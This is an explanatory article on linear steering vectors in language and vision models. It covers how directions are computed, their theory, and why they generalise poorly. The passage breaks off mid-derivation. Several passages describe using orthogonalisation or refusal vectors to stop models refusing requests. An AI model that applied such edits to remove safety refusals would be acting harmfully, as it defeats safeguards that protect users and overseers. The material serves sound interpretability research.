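# Linear steering directions and how well they hold up under distribution shift

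## What a steering direction is and how it is used

A steering direction is a vector that a researcher adds to, or removes from, a neural network's internal state while the network runs, to change its output without changing its weights. In language models, steering directions can raise or lower the rate at which a model refuses requests, flatters the user or brings up a chosen topic. In image generators, similar vectors can add a smile to a face. Finding a direction takes little compute. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) computed one in less than five minutes on a single graphics processor. Researchers compute a direction from one set of examples and then apply it to inputs outside that set. How well it works on those inputs depends on assumptions about how networks store information, and those assumptions are only partly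 true.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A neural network processes an input in a sequence of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and outputs another list, called an activation. A language model splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes one activation for every token at every layer. In GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, an activation has 1,600 numbers, so one can picture it as a point in a space with 1,600 dimensions.

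Most current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer does not replace the activation it receives. It computes an update and adds it on. If h is the activation entering a layer, the activation leaving it is

h + (attention update) + (feed-forward update),

where the attention step brings in information from other tokens and the feed-forward step works on each token separately. The running total is the residual stream. After the last layer the model rescales this total to a standard size and converts it into a probability for each possible next token. Since every layer only adds, a vector that someone inserts halfway through the network is still part of the sum at the end, together with whatever changes it caused in the layers between.

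### Addition and orthogonalisation

There are two basic interventions. Addition pushes the activation along the steering direction v:

h → h + αv

The number α is the steering strength, and a negative α pushes the other way. Orthogonalisation removes whatever part of the activation already lies along v. For a vector v of length 1,

h → h − (v·h)v

The dot product v·h measures how far h extends along v. If h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), addition with α = 2 gives (5, 4), while orthogonalisation gives (0, 4). Addition moves every activation by the same amount, whereas orthogonalisation moves each one by whatever amount brings its value along v to zero. That value then carries no information about the input.

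In a well-known example of addition, *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) subtracted GPT-2-XL's activation for the word "Hate" from its activation for "Love". They added the result while the model continued the sentence "I hate you because", and the model wrote a declaration of love instead of an insult. A vector for weddings, added at the best layer, raised the share of completions about weddings from about 2% to more than 90%. Panickssery and colleagues steered Meta's Llama 2 with a direction for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user says. Asked about eating only dessert at every meal, the model called it a great idea at α = 2 and advised against it at α = −2.

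Orthogonalisation suits cases where the aim is to delete a concept, and researchers have used it to stop models from refusing requests. As Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, point out, it removes the concept only if the concept lies along that one direction. This is a real worry. Their survey cites a study that found 800 mutually perpendicular vectors, each of which steered a model towards writing code. Deleting one would leave 799. (The surveyors allow that this may be an artefact of the search method.)

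Steering also requires choosing a layer and the token positions to change. Middle layers usually work best. Turner and colleagues changed positions at the start of the prompt, while Panickssery and colleagues changed every position after the prompt.

### Steering strength and its cost

If α is too small, steering has no effect, and if it is too large, the text becomes incoherent. Turner and colleagues usually kept their coefficient below 15. When they tried the wedding vector at 100, they got broken half-sentences about "the being of it". *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) describes some small models that break down by repeating one word ("contentment contentment") and others, such as Qwen2.5, that switch to Chinese. The paper measures quality by perplexity, a score of how badly a language model predicts a text. This makes repetition easy to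 miss, because repeated words are very predictable.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) gives the fullest account of why this happens. It analyses a simplified language model that has learned its training data perfectly, then checks the predictions on eleven real models. In the simplified model, the probability of the target concept rises with the steering strength α along an S-shaped curve, but the probability of most individual words rises, peaks and then falls. Words unrelated to the concept peak first, which leaves a useful range of α where the concept's words dominate and the probability is still spread over many of them. Above that range, a few words take nearly all the probability. The peaks also occur at different values of α for different prompts, so no single strength is best for every input.

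They also proved that, for small α, the model's average prediction error grows in proportion to α². Training has already brought the error to its minimum, so a push away from there can only raise it. Text on the steered topic can still become easier to predict, because the result only covers the average over all text. The wedding vector cut GPT-2-XL's perplexity on sentences from wedding-related documents by about an eighth and hardly changed it on other sentences.

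When α is very large, h + αv consists almost entirely of αv. The rescaling step before the output cancels α, so the model's output depends almost entirely on v, whatever the prompt was. Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered with a direction for joy at α = 200 and found words like "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" among the most likely next words. (Values of α from different studies are not directly comparable because their vectors differ in length.) Wehner and colleagues give a more general explanation for damage at moderate strengths: steering pushes activations outside the range that later layers normally receive.

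How much steering degrades a model's output varies a lot. Panickssery and colleagues found little change on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but they used only small multipliers because larger ones spoiled the text. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) covered many behaviours and reported average coherence scores of 49.3 under steering and about 88 when a prompt requested the same behaviour.

### The linear representation hypothesis

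The usual explanation for why adding one fixed vector has a sensible effect is the linear representation hypothesis, which says that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. The idea goes back to word vectors, where the vector for "king" minus the one for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". Even for word vectors, how well this pattern held depended on the test. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, recall that one set of word vectors solved 75% of such analogies on an early benchmark and under 30% on a larger one.

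The hypothesis has a strong form, on which all features are directions, and a weak form, on which some are. The strong form is false, since several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for instance. The weak form is nearly impossible to refute, because any counterexample can count as one of the exceptions. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim of linearity to name a model, a place in the network, a feature and a set of inputs, and to specify whether the feature is merely readable from the activation or whether the model uses it to produce its output. A classifier can show whether the feature is readable, but showing that the model uses it requires an intervention, such as steering.

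Steering relies on an assumption between the strong form and the weak one. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a formal version from earlier work by Park and colleagues, in which adding a concept's direction to an activation must make the concept more probable in the output. For one vector to work on many inputs, this must hold for all of them. Turner and colleagues explicitly assumed that the direction for love versus hate stays about the same "across a broad class of inputs", but they did not specify how broad that class is.

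### Separable classes and consistent directions

People often confuse two claims. One is that a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) separates activations with the concept from activations without it. The other is that introducing the concept always moves an activation the same way. A made-up example with two inputs and two-number activations shows how one claim can be true when the other is false.

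| Input | Without the concept | With the concept | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | (1, 4) | (1, 4) |
| B | (0, 4) | (1, 0) | (1, −4) |

The first number alone separates the classes perfectly: it is 0 without the concept and 1 with it. But the concept raises the second number for A and lowers it for B, so the cosine similarity of the two changes (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular, −1 for opposite) is about −0.88. The most common way to compute a steering direction is to subtract the average activation without the concept from the average with it. Here that gives (1, 0), whose similarity to either change is only 0.24. Adding this direction to A's activation yields (1, 0), which is on the correct side of the boundary but matches B's activation with the concept instead of A's. If later layers use the second number, the output for A will be wrong, even though a classifier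 based only on the boundary will classify the steered activation as having the concept.

Conversely, a direction can be perfectly consistent even when the two classes overlap. For example, if activations without the concept sit at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line and the concept moves each of them up by 1, the two classes share three of their four values.

Classes can also separate for reasons unrelated to the concept. Panickssery and colleagues took activations at the answer letter of multiple-choice questions, and these always separate by letter (A or B), whether or not they separate by behaviour. The vector that detects a feature also need not be the vector that represents it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) illustrates this with "cat" and "happy". If the directions that represent them are not perpendicular, a vector that detects "cat" without responding to "happy" must differ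 from the cat direction.

In real image models, a concept direction that is consistent within one setting often doesn't carry over to another. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) tested 46 models on ten concept changes, such as two to three or clean to dirty, each in several settings. "Three" might be a handwritten digit, three raised fingers or three spheres. The direction of a change was more consistent than chance in 99.1% of tests within a setting, but it carried over between settings in only 52.2%. Real photographs rarely come in exact pairs, so the researchers matched similar images, which adds noise. This noise is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because the tests within settings used the same matching.

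### From measuring concepts to steering with them

In vision, these vectors were first used for measurement. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017, published at a conference in 2018). They trained a linear classifier to tell, for example, striped images from random ones, took the vector perpendicular to its boundary, and calculated whether a tiny step along that vector would raise the network's score for "zebra". They didn't use the vectors for steering, but they ran into two problems that also affect steering. First, any random collection of images also yields a vector, so they retrained each one, typically 500 times, and kept only those with stable results. Second, a vector can capture more than the concept it is named for. When they ranked pictures of stripes by a "CEO" vector, pinstripes came first.

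Activation addition, the love-and-hate method, followed for language models in 2023. It needed only one pair of prompts, but it was fragile, and using "Love" without subtracting "Hate" failed on the same sentence. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) named the wider field and applied it to honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Contrastive activation addition, which Panickssery and colleagues released in December 2023 and published in 2024, replaced the single pair with an average over hundreds to reduce noise. Each pair was one question with two different answer letters, which kept differences other than the behaviour as small as possible. The results were uneven even on questions of the same format. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, steering towards corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or modification) raised the probability of the matching answer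 from 0.57 to 0.83, but steering towards sycophancy lowered it slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60.

Researchers have since applied the method to truthfulness, social bias, writing style and reasoning. Wehner and colleagues tallied published comparisons and found that steering and related methods controlled behaviour better than prompting in 18 cases and worse in 7. Most of those comparisons come from papers that propose a steering method, so steering's real advantage is probably smaller.

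### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is any systematic difference between the inputs used to produce a direction and the inputs it is applied to. The mildest kind changes the wording or the answer format, such as a rephrased question, different standing instructions, or free text in place of a choice between A and B. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes generalisation as often poor even when prompts are only slightly reworded.

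A new setting is a larger change. The concept stays the same but its surroundings differ, as with digits and fingers. The direction itself may then be different, in which case no choice of α will correct for the change. Corruption of the input, such as blur or noise in an image or typing errors in a text, leaves the concept and the setting the same but causes the network to compute an unusual activation.

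All of these change h, the activation to be steered, whereas corrupted examples change v, the direction itself. If some examples are mislabeled, or if the positive examples differ from the negative ones in more than the concept, the direction is inaccurate from the start, and the error affects every input, including clean and familiar ones. Cleaning up the examples fixes the direction but doesn't help when the input itself is corrupted, as with a blurred photograph.

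## Theory: how each method computes a direction

Each method below takes two sets of activations from the same layer, one from positive examples (inputs with the concept) and one from negative examples (inputs without it), and returns a single vector v. Some methods compare the averages of the two sets, some fit a boundary between them, and others find the line along which activations vary most. The resulting vectors can differ a lot, and the best one depends on how it will be used.

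In the formulas, μ₊ and μ₋ are the mean activations of the positive and negative examples, δ = μ₊ − μ₋ is their difference, and p is the share of examples that are positive.

### Averages

The difference of means is v = δ. It has a natural scale, since adding it once (α = 1) moves the average negative activation exactly onto the average positive one. But outliers can distort it. If five positive examples have the values 1, 1, 1, 1 and 11 at some coordinate, their mean is 3. The difference of medians uses the median of each coordinate instead (here 1), but these medians depend on the choice of axes, so rotating the activation space can change the direction. *Steering Awareness* (2025) lists another option, the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to the examples and doesn't depend on the axes.

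Vision researchers use two more formulas, and Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *SWORDBENCH*, include both in a benchmark of steering methods for image models. The pattern method labels each example y = 1 (positive) or y = 0 (negative) and computes

v = Cov(h, y) / Var(y),

which measures how each coordinate of the activation h changes with the label. The other formula, which Schmalwasser and colleagues introduced in *FastCAV* (2025), subtracts the mean of all examples from the mean of the positive ones.

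Both are the difference of means in another form. The mean of all examples is pμ₊ + (1 − p)μ₋, and the mean of y is p. Therefore

Cov(h, y) = E[hy] − E[h]E[y] = pμ₊ − p[pμ₊ + (1 − p)μ₋] = p(1 − p)δ.

The variance of a 0-or-1 label is p(1 − p), so the quotient is δ, whatever the value of p. For FastCAV,

μ₊ − [pμ₊ + (1 − p)μ₋] = (1 − p)δ,

which is δ/2 when the classes are the same size. Zaigrajew and colleagues rescale every vector to length 1, and after that the three formulas give the same vector. Unequal class sizes change only the length of the FastCAV vector. (It matters much more which examples are in each class.)

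### Boundaries

Logistic regression models the probability that an activation h belongs to the positive class as 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)). Training chooses the weights w and constant b that make the true labels most probable, usually with a penalty on long w. The steering direction is v = w. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* points out that w can separate the classes better than δ does, because it is fitted to all the training activations, not just the two centres.

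A support vector machine (SVM) looks for the boundary with the widest empty margin on either side. With labels t = 1 and t = −1, it minimises

½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − t(w·h + b)),

where C sets the penalty for examples inside the margin or on the wrong side. Examples well clear of the boundary add nothing to the sum, so w depends only on those at or inside the margin, the support vectors. The margin has width 2/‖w‖. If the classes move further apart, w therefore gets shorter while δ gets longer. This doesn't matter for orthogonalisation, which uses a vector of length 1, but anyone who wants to add w to an activation has to choose a new length for it.

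The linear discriminant has an explicit formula. Let Σ be the within-class covariance matrix, which records how much the coordinates vary among examples of the same class and how they vary together. Then

v = Σ⁻¹δ.

The vector Σ⁻¹δ maximises (v·δ)²/(vᵀΣv), the squared gap between the class means along v divided by the variance within each class along v. The square root of this ratio is d', a standard measure of separation. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ shrinks the components of δ along high-variance directions and enlarges those along low-variance ones.

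These classifiers can give the same direction. If both classes are Gaussian (bell-shaped) with the same covariance, logistic regression with unlimited data finds the discriminant direction. If the spread is also the same in every direction, Σ⁻¹ only rescales δ, so the discriminant points along the difference of means. *FastCAV* uses this case to link its formula to the discriminant, and argues that in high-dimensional spaces its direction is also identical to the SVM's. That conclusion depends on the equal-spread assumption, which real activations don't satisfy.

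In practice researchers often have hundreds of examples and activations with thousands of numbers. Σ then has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, handle this by adding a multiple of the identity matrix:

v = (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ.

A very large λ gives δ, and a smaller λ corrects more strongly for the covariance. With so few examples, as λ approaches 0, the direction approaches the part of δ perpendicular to all the variation within the classes, rather than the true discriminant. Logistic regression on separable classes approaches the SVM direction as its length penalty approaches zero.

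*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared the directions computed by logistic regression and the difference of means in a Llama and a Qwen model. For compassion, their average cosine similarity was 0.99 in Llama and 0.98 in Qwen. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but 0.80 (an angle of about 37 degrees) in Qwen, where the classes overlapped more. The paper suggests that logistic regression may be preferable in such harder cases because it optimises separation. That is reasonable for detecting honesty, but it doesn't follow for steering, as the worked example below shows.

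### Lines of greatest variation

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the line along which a set of points varies most, called the first principal component. Applied to all the activations together, it ignores the labels. The covariance of the pooled activations is

Σ + p(1 − p)δδᵀ,

so the first component lies near δ only if the gap between the classes contributes more variance than anything else, such as topic or text length. Zaigrajew and colleagues also include a variant that uses only the positive examples, in which δ plays no part at all. PCA doesn't determine which end of the line is positive either, so the researcher still needs labels to choose the sign.

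Zou and colleagues introduced Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT), which applies PCA to the differences between paired positive and negative examples. It rescales each difference to length 1 and takes the first principal component as the direction. Subtraction cancels whatever the two examples in a pair share, and rescaling prevents a few large differences from dominating. Zaigrajew and colleagues pair each image with its exact counterpart when they have one, and at random otherwise.

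The result of PCA depends on whether the implementation first subtracts the mean of the differences. Ordinary PCA does, but here the mean is the signal. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) considers an ideal dataset in which every pair differs by the same vector v\*. The differences then have no variance, so there is no first principal component. If the implementation keeps the mean, or reverses the sign of a random half of the differences, the first component is exactly v\*. The paper's objection therefore applies only to the version that subtracts the mean. With noisy pairs, both versions can drift towards whatever varies most.

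### Single coordinates and sparse features

AurA, a method by Suau and colleagues, treats each coordinate as a separate detector. It computes the coordinate's AUC, which is the chance that a random positive example has a higher value there than a random negative one. The weight is

v_j = 2(AUC_j − 0.5)

if the AUC is above 0.5, and zero otherwise. A coordinate that always separates the classes gets weight 1, and a useless one gets 0. But a coordinate that the concept reliably lowers also gets 0, so AurA misses any part of a concept that works by reducing values. AUC depends only on the order of the values, so the weights also contain no information about how far the concept moves each coordinate.

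Another family of methods first translates the activation into features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Its encoder computes

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and its decoder reconstructs the activation as W_dec z. Each column of W_dec is a vector in activation space that represents one feature. Training needs no concept labels, only accurate reconstruction from few active features. Zaigrajew and colleagues allow 64 active features at a time and use a dictionary 32 times as large as the activation, which means 24,576 features for an activation of 768 numbers. Researchers hope that each feature will match one recognisable concept.

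The simplest way to get a steering direction is to take the difference of means in the features and decode it:

v = W_dec(z̄₊ − z̄₋).

Because the decoder is linear, v is the mean reconstruction of the positive examples minus the mean reconstruction of the negative ones. It therefore differs from δ only by the part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

A method has to select features to get a substantially different direction. Sparse activation steering discards rare features and those active in both classes, assuming that shared features represent context. This could also discard a feature that is weakly active without the concept and strongly active with it. Another method, S&PTopK, selects 16 features, fits a logistic regression to them, and combines the matching rows of the encoder instead of the columns of the decoder. An encoder row detects a feature, while a decoder column represents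 it, as with the "cat" and "happy" vectors earlier. The resulting direction is more like a probe direction than a difference of means.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose each activation is a pair of numbers and the class means differ by δ = (2, 0). Within each class, both numbers have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The second number has the same mean in both classes, so it can't detect the concept by itself, but it predicts most of the noise in the first.

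The linear discriminant uses this correlation by subtracting 0.9 times the second number from the first. The result has a variance of only 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while the gap between the class means is still 2. Separation therefore rises from d' = 2 to 2/√0.19, or about 4.6, and AUC rises from about 0.92 to 0.999. The discriminant points along (2, −1.8), about 42 degrees from δ.

The same vector only partly removes the concept. Orthogonalising against the discriminant turns the mean difference from (2, 0) into about (0.90, 0.99), which has length 1.34, two-thirds of the original. A new classifier could still separate the classes with d' of about 1. Orthogonalising against δ sets the first coordinate of every point to zero and leaves no mean difference.

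Addition has a similar problem. Adding the discriminant lowers the second number, which the concept does not affect. Adding any multiple of the discriminant leaves the negative mean at least 1.34 from the positive mean, whereas adding δ moves the negative mean exactly onto the positive mean.

The table gives the result for each kind of method, assuming balanced classes and plenty of data. The LAT result also assumes that pairs are random, the mean is not subtracted, and the differences are not rescaled.

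| Method | Direction | Angle from δ | Separation (d') | Mean difference left after orthogonalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means or medians, pattern method, FastCAV, AurA | (1, 0) | 0° | 2.0 | 0 |
| Linear discriminant | (1, −0.9) | 42° | 4.6 | 1.34 |
| LAT | (1, 0.38) | 21° | 1.5 | 0.72 |
| PCA, all examples | (1, 0.59) | 30° | 1.3 | 1.01 |
| PCA, positive examples only | (1, 1) | 45° | 1.0 | 1.41 |

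The PCA and LAT directions lean towards the shared noise, and the discriminant direction leans away from it. If every pair differed by exactly (2, 0), LAT would return δ.

One can recover the direction of δ from the discriminant. In 2014 work on brain imaging, Haufe and colleagues distinguished a classifier's filter (the weights that extract a signal) from its pattern (how the signal appears in the data). Multiplying the filter by the covariance of all the data gives the pattern. In the example, that covariance has rows (2, 0.9) and (0.9, 1), and multiplying it by (2, −1.8) gives (2.38, 0), which is parallel to δ. The pattern method is named after this result.

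Erasure can use both vectors together. Belrose and colleagues' method LEACE finds the smallest linear edit, in squared distance, after which no linear classifier can detect the concept. For two classes, it measures the concept with the discriminant and subtracts a proportional amount of δ. In the example, with values measured from the overall mean, LEACE replaces the first number with 0.9 times the second. Orthogonalisation replaces it with zero, which also destroys variation unrelated to the concept. If the true label of every input is available, a simpler edit is optimal. The research group EleutherAI proved that this edit subtracts Cov(h, y)/Var(y) times (y − p), which equals δ(y − p) by the argument above.

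So the direction that best separates the classes may not be the best one for steering. Sadeghi and Becker tested this by varying λ in three language models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared directions at strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on neutral text equally. For truthfulness, the best probe direction shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as δ did. For sentiment, the best probe direction steered about as well as δ, and directions between the two steered 27% to 56% better. But this gain disappeared in two of the three models when the probe and the steering test used the same texts. In nearly every test, the best steering direction was closer to δ than the best probe direction was.

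### Optimality by squared error

Why should δ be a good choice in general? Im and Li give the simplest argument. Suppose each negative activation h₋ has a positive partner h₊, and the aim is to choose v so that h₋ + v lands as near as possible to h₊ on average. The quantity to minimise is

E‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖².

The pair difference d = h₊ − h₋ has average δ, so E‖d − v‖² = E‖d − δ‖² + ‖δ − v‖². Only the second term depends on v, and it reaches its minimum of zero when v = δ. This holds for any data distribution for which these averages exist.

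The theorem assumes little, so its guarantee is weak, and the best single vector may still be poor. In the earlier two-input table, where the changes were (1, 4) and (1, −4), the optimal vector (1, 0) only reduces the average squared error from 17 to 16. How the examples are paired doesn't affect the optimal vector, because the average difference is the same for every pairing.

The more serious assumption is that distance in activation space is a good measure of success. The formula weights errors in all directions equally, but a small error along a direction that later layers use heavily may matter more than a large error elsewhere.

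Im and Li also explain why a classifier sometimes gives nearly the same direction as δ. If training starts with w = 0, the classifier assigns every example a probability of one half, and if the classes are balanced, the first training step moves w exactly along δ. Later steps rotate w towards the direction that best separates the training examples.

Im and Li tested the methods on seven behaviours in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, steering at the same layer each time. The difference of means performed best on all seven. For corrigibility, the average probability of the intended answer was 86% with the difference of means, 79% with the classifier and 64% with PCA of differences. This agrees with the theorem, but the comparison may be somewhat unfair to the classifier. Im and Li set the length of its vector to the standard deviation of the activations along it, which made the vector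 much too short in their own illustration. They tried multipliers only up to 3, which may not have been enough to compensate.

### Optimality against an unknown readout

A 2023 blog post by EleutherAI starts from the model's output instead. It supposes that later layers measure the concept with a linear score β·h + c, where β is unknown, and assumes only that this score predicts the labels better than a constant would. A score can do so only if it is higher on average for positive examples, so β·δ > 0 and adding δ always raises the score. Adding any direction not parallel to δ lowers the score for some β that satisfies the assumption.

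In the two-dimensional example, for instance, a score with weights (1, 2) separates the classes weakly, with d' of about 0.7, which is enough to satisfy the assumption. Adding δ raises the score by 2, but adding the discriminant vector (2, −1.8) lowers it by 1.6, even though that vector is a far better detector.

This worst-case argument guarantees that δ has an effect in the intended direction, but not that the effect is large, and the worst possible β may be nothing like the one in a real model. The argument also assumes that the rest of the network acts as a linear score, in which case adding δ would shift the score by the same amount for every input and never in the wrong direction. *Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier studies found vectors that reversed the intended behaviour on some inputs, so at least one of these assumptions fails in practice.

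The direction a method favours depends on its objective. According to *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026), many steering methods implicitly maximise the log-density ratio, log p₊(h) − log p₋(h). This ratio is high where activations are much more typical of desired behaviour than of undesired behaviour. For two Gaussian classes with the same covariance, it rises fastest along the linear discriminant, Σ⁻¹δ. But the ratio can keep growing as an activation moves far from both classes, where later layers may no longer work properly. Dalili and colleagues built a method on this objective that adapts its direction and strength to each input, but they acknowledge that their theory doesn't prove the practical version optimal.

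### Affine steering: matching means and covariances

*Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) replaces h with Wh + b, where W is a matrix, which is more general than only adding a vector. It edits only the source class (toxic text, for instance), so that its mean matches the mean of the target class (non-toxic text). Of the edits that do this, it uses the one that changes the activations least in squared distance.

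Equal means are a natural requirement because Belrose and colleagues proved that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if the class means are equal.

Call the source mean μ₋ and the target mean μ₊. Any edit that satisfies the requirement moves an activation by

(W − I)(h − μ₋) + δ.

The first term averages to zero over the source class, so it adds to the total change without helping to match the means. The smallest edit that matches the means therefore sets W = I, which leaves h + δ. Even when far more flexible edits are available, the best one just adds the difference of means.

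Matching the means doesn't match the spread. Singh and colleagues therefore add a second requirement, that the classes also have the same covariance. The solution, which they call MiMiC (Minimally Modified Counterfactuals), is

W = Σ₋^(−1/2) (Σ₋^(1/2) Σ₊ Σ₋^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ₋^(−1/2), b = μ₊ − Wμ₋,

where Σ₋ and Σ₊ are the covariances of the source and target classes. In one dimension W is just the ratio of the standard deviations. If the source class has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the target class has mean 2 and standard deviation 3, then MiMiC moves an activation at 1 to 5. Both points are one standard deviation above their class mean. Adding δ would move it to 3.

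If the classes are Gaussian, MiMiC is also the optimal transport map between them, meaning it turns one distribution into the other with the smallest mean squared change to the activations. The vector it adds depends on the activation, so there is no single steering direction unless the two covariances are equal. In that case, as in the two-dimensional example, W is the identity and MiMiC just adds δ.

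The extra step helped in most of Singh and colleagues' tests. In one, a classifier predicted people's professions from a model's activations on their biographies, and the researchers measured the gap in its accuracy between men and women within each profession. With Llama 2, mean matching reduced this gap only from 0.143 to 0.139, while MiMiC reduced it to 0.085 and lowered overall accuracy by 0.3 percentage points. With GPT-2, mean matching alone achieved most of the reduction. In text generation with GPT-2 Large, the share of prompts that led to a toxic completion fell from 25% to 16% with mean matching and to 9% with MiMiC, though perplexity rose from about 25 to 31. On a dialect-bias task, the two methods did about equally well.

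The theorem's assumptions are demanding. The first is that one can tell which class each input belongs to. For gender, Singh and colleagues trained a classifier that was right 96.8% of the time. For toxicity, they assigned each input to the class with the nearer mean. Ordinary steering skips this step and adds δ to every input. This shifts both class means equally, so the distance between them doesn't change and the theorem doesn't apply.

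The guarantee also covers only linear classifiers, but later layers of a network are nonlinear and can use differences that remain after the means match. For MiMiC, both covariance matrices must be invertible, which again requires more examples than dimensions. Singh and colleagues compressed Llama 2's activations to 768 dimensions for the biography test.

Finally, the means and covariances must describe the inputs to be steered. The toxicity test computed them from the last token of complete sentences but applied the edit at every step of generation. The paper suggests that this mismatch may explain why other methods reduced toxicity more.

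### Genesis steering and the principal axis

Bodin and colleagues focus on the choice of examples. They compute an ordinary difference of means from the model's own fine-tuning data and call the result a genesis vector. For refusal, the positive examples are requests paired with a refusal in that data, and the negative examples are requests paired with a helpful answer.

Their theorem concerns the shortest route across the boundary between the classes. It assumes that the fine-tuning activations have an elliptical density, meaning that points of equal density form ellipsoids around the overall mean. It also assumes principal-axis separability, meaning that a flat boundary perpendicular to one of the ellipsoids' axes, not necessarily the longest, separates the classes perfectly.

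The proof uses symmetry. Reflecting any activation across the chosen axis gives an equally likely point on the same side of the boundary, and therefore in the same class. Averaging over the class cancels all components perpendicular to the axis, so both class means lie on the axis and δ points along it. Since the axis is perpendicular to the boundary, no other direction crosses the boundary in a shorter distance.

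The shortest way across any flat boundary is perpendicular to it, and a perfect classifier would give this direction. δ also has this direction under the theorem's assumptions, but not in the two-dimensional example. There, the best boundary is perpendicular to (2, −1.8), while the pooled data has its long axis along (1, 0.59), so the boundary is not perpendicular to either the long or the short axis of the data. Crossing a boundary also doesn't necessarily change the model's behaviour.

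The elliptical assumption also fails when a concept's classes form two distinct clusters, which looks like the easiest case for steering. An elliptical density is equal at all points the same distance from the centre, measured relative to the ellipsoid. Two clusters instead produce high density in two opposite places and low density elsewhere at that distance.

The theorem holds for any dataset that meets the two conditions, so it does not by itself justify preferring fine-tuning data. The evidence for that preference is mixed. Bodin and colleagues built vectors from seven safety datasets, three of which were used to fine-tune Tülu-3-8B, an open model with published training data. They scored each vector by the share of prompts on which at least one steering strength produced the intended switch between refusing and complying. On Tülu, vectors from the three fine-tuning datasets scored 0.92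 to 0.99, and the others scored 0.73 to 0.98. But the same three datasets also did better on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is not known to have been trained on any of the seven. Their average advantage was larger there (0.09) than on Tülu (about 0.07), so they may have scored higher because they are better datasets rather than because Tülu was trained on them.

Most companies don't publish their fine-tuning data, so Bodin and colleagues also tried to guess which examples a model had trained on. Their second theorem shows when this should help. If half the candidate examples come from the training data, and the selection keeps 80% of those but only 10% of the rest, the error in the estimated class mean falls to 22% of its original size. The theorem assumes that selection doesn't shift the average of either group, but they found that it did. Random thirds of a dataset gave nearly the same direction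 as the whole, while the thirds with the highest or lowest scores gave noticeably different ones. On Llama, vectors from the top-scoring examples steered worse than vectors from random examples, by 0.06 to 0.45 on the same scale.

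## Theory: why paired examples should differ only in the concept

A method that computes a direction from two sets of examples can't separate the concept from anything else that differs between the sets. If the polite texts in a dataset are also longer than the rude ones, the direction for politeness will partly be a direction for length. The usual safeguard is to build the examples in pairs that differ only in the concept. How much this helps depends on the method, and the most common one doesn't use the information about which examples are paired.

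### Counterfactual parity

Sonthalia and colleagues describe each input by a list of values, one for each concept. For a handwritten digit, the list might contain the number, the writing style and the stroke width. They define a counterfactual pair as two inputs whose lists differ in exactly one entry. A dataset has counterfactual parity if every positive example has a negative partner that differs from it only in the target concept.

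The phrase comes from Zaigrajew and colleagues, who use it once, to say that LAT succeeds only under "the counterfactual parity assumption", and never define it. The definition above is a reconstruction from how they build their pairs, which is to copy a photograph and overlay a watermark on the copy. (In fairness research, for example in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019), the phrase has an unrelated meaning, a condition on how a model treats different groups of people.)

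Balance is a weaker condition, which holds if every other feature is equally common among the positive and negative examples. Parity implies balance, but a dataset can be balanced without containing any counterfactual pairs.

### The difference of means when concepts add

Predicting the effect of an imbalance requires a model of how concepts combine in an activation. ojorgensen (2023), in *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions*, treats an activation as a constant centre plus one vector for each feature present. The centre is large. When ojorgensen averaged GPT-2-XL's activations over fantasy stories, science fiction and sports stories, and looked up the words closest to each average, all three lists began with "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". Subtracting the centre produced "Elven" and "warrior" for fantasy, and "cosmic" and "interstellar" for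 science fiction. Sports still gave words with no clear theme, such as "swirling" and "clenched", but subtracting the average over stories of mixed genres instead produced "scoreboard" and "Wembley". This evidence is anecdotal, as ojorgensen admits, but it fits the idea that subtraction cancels whatever two sets of texts share.

In symbols, the model is

h = m + y u + x₁f₁ + x₂f₂ + …,

where m is the centre, u is the concept's vector, and y is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not. The vectors f₁, f₂ and so on belong to the other features, and each x is 1 or 0 in the same way. Let q_j⁺ be the share of positive examples that have feature j, and q_j⁻ the share of negative examples that have it. The class means are then

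μ₊ = m + u + Σ q_j⁺ f_j and μ₋ = m + Σ q_j⁻ f_j,

and the difference of means is

δ = u + Σ (q_j⁺ − q_j⁻) f_j.

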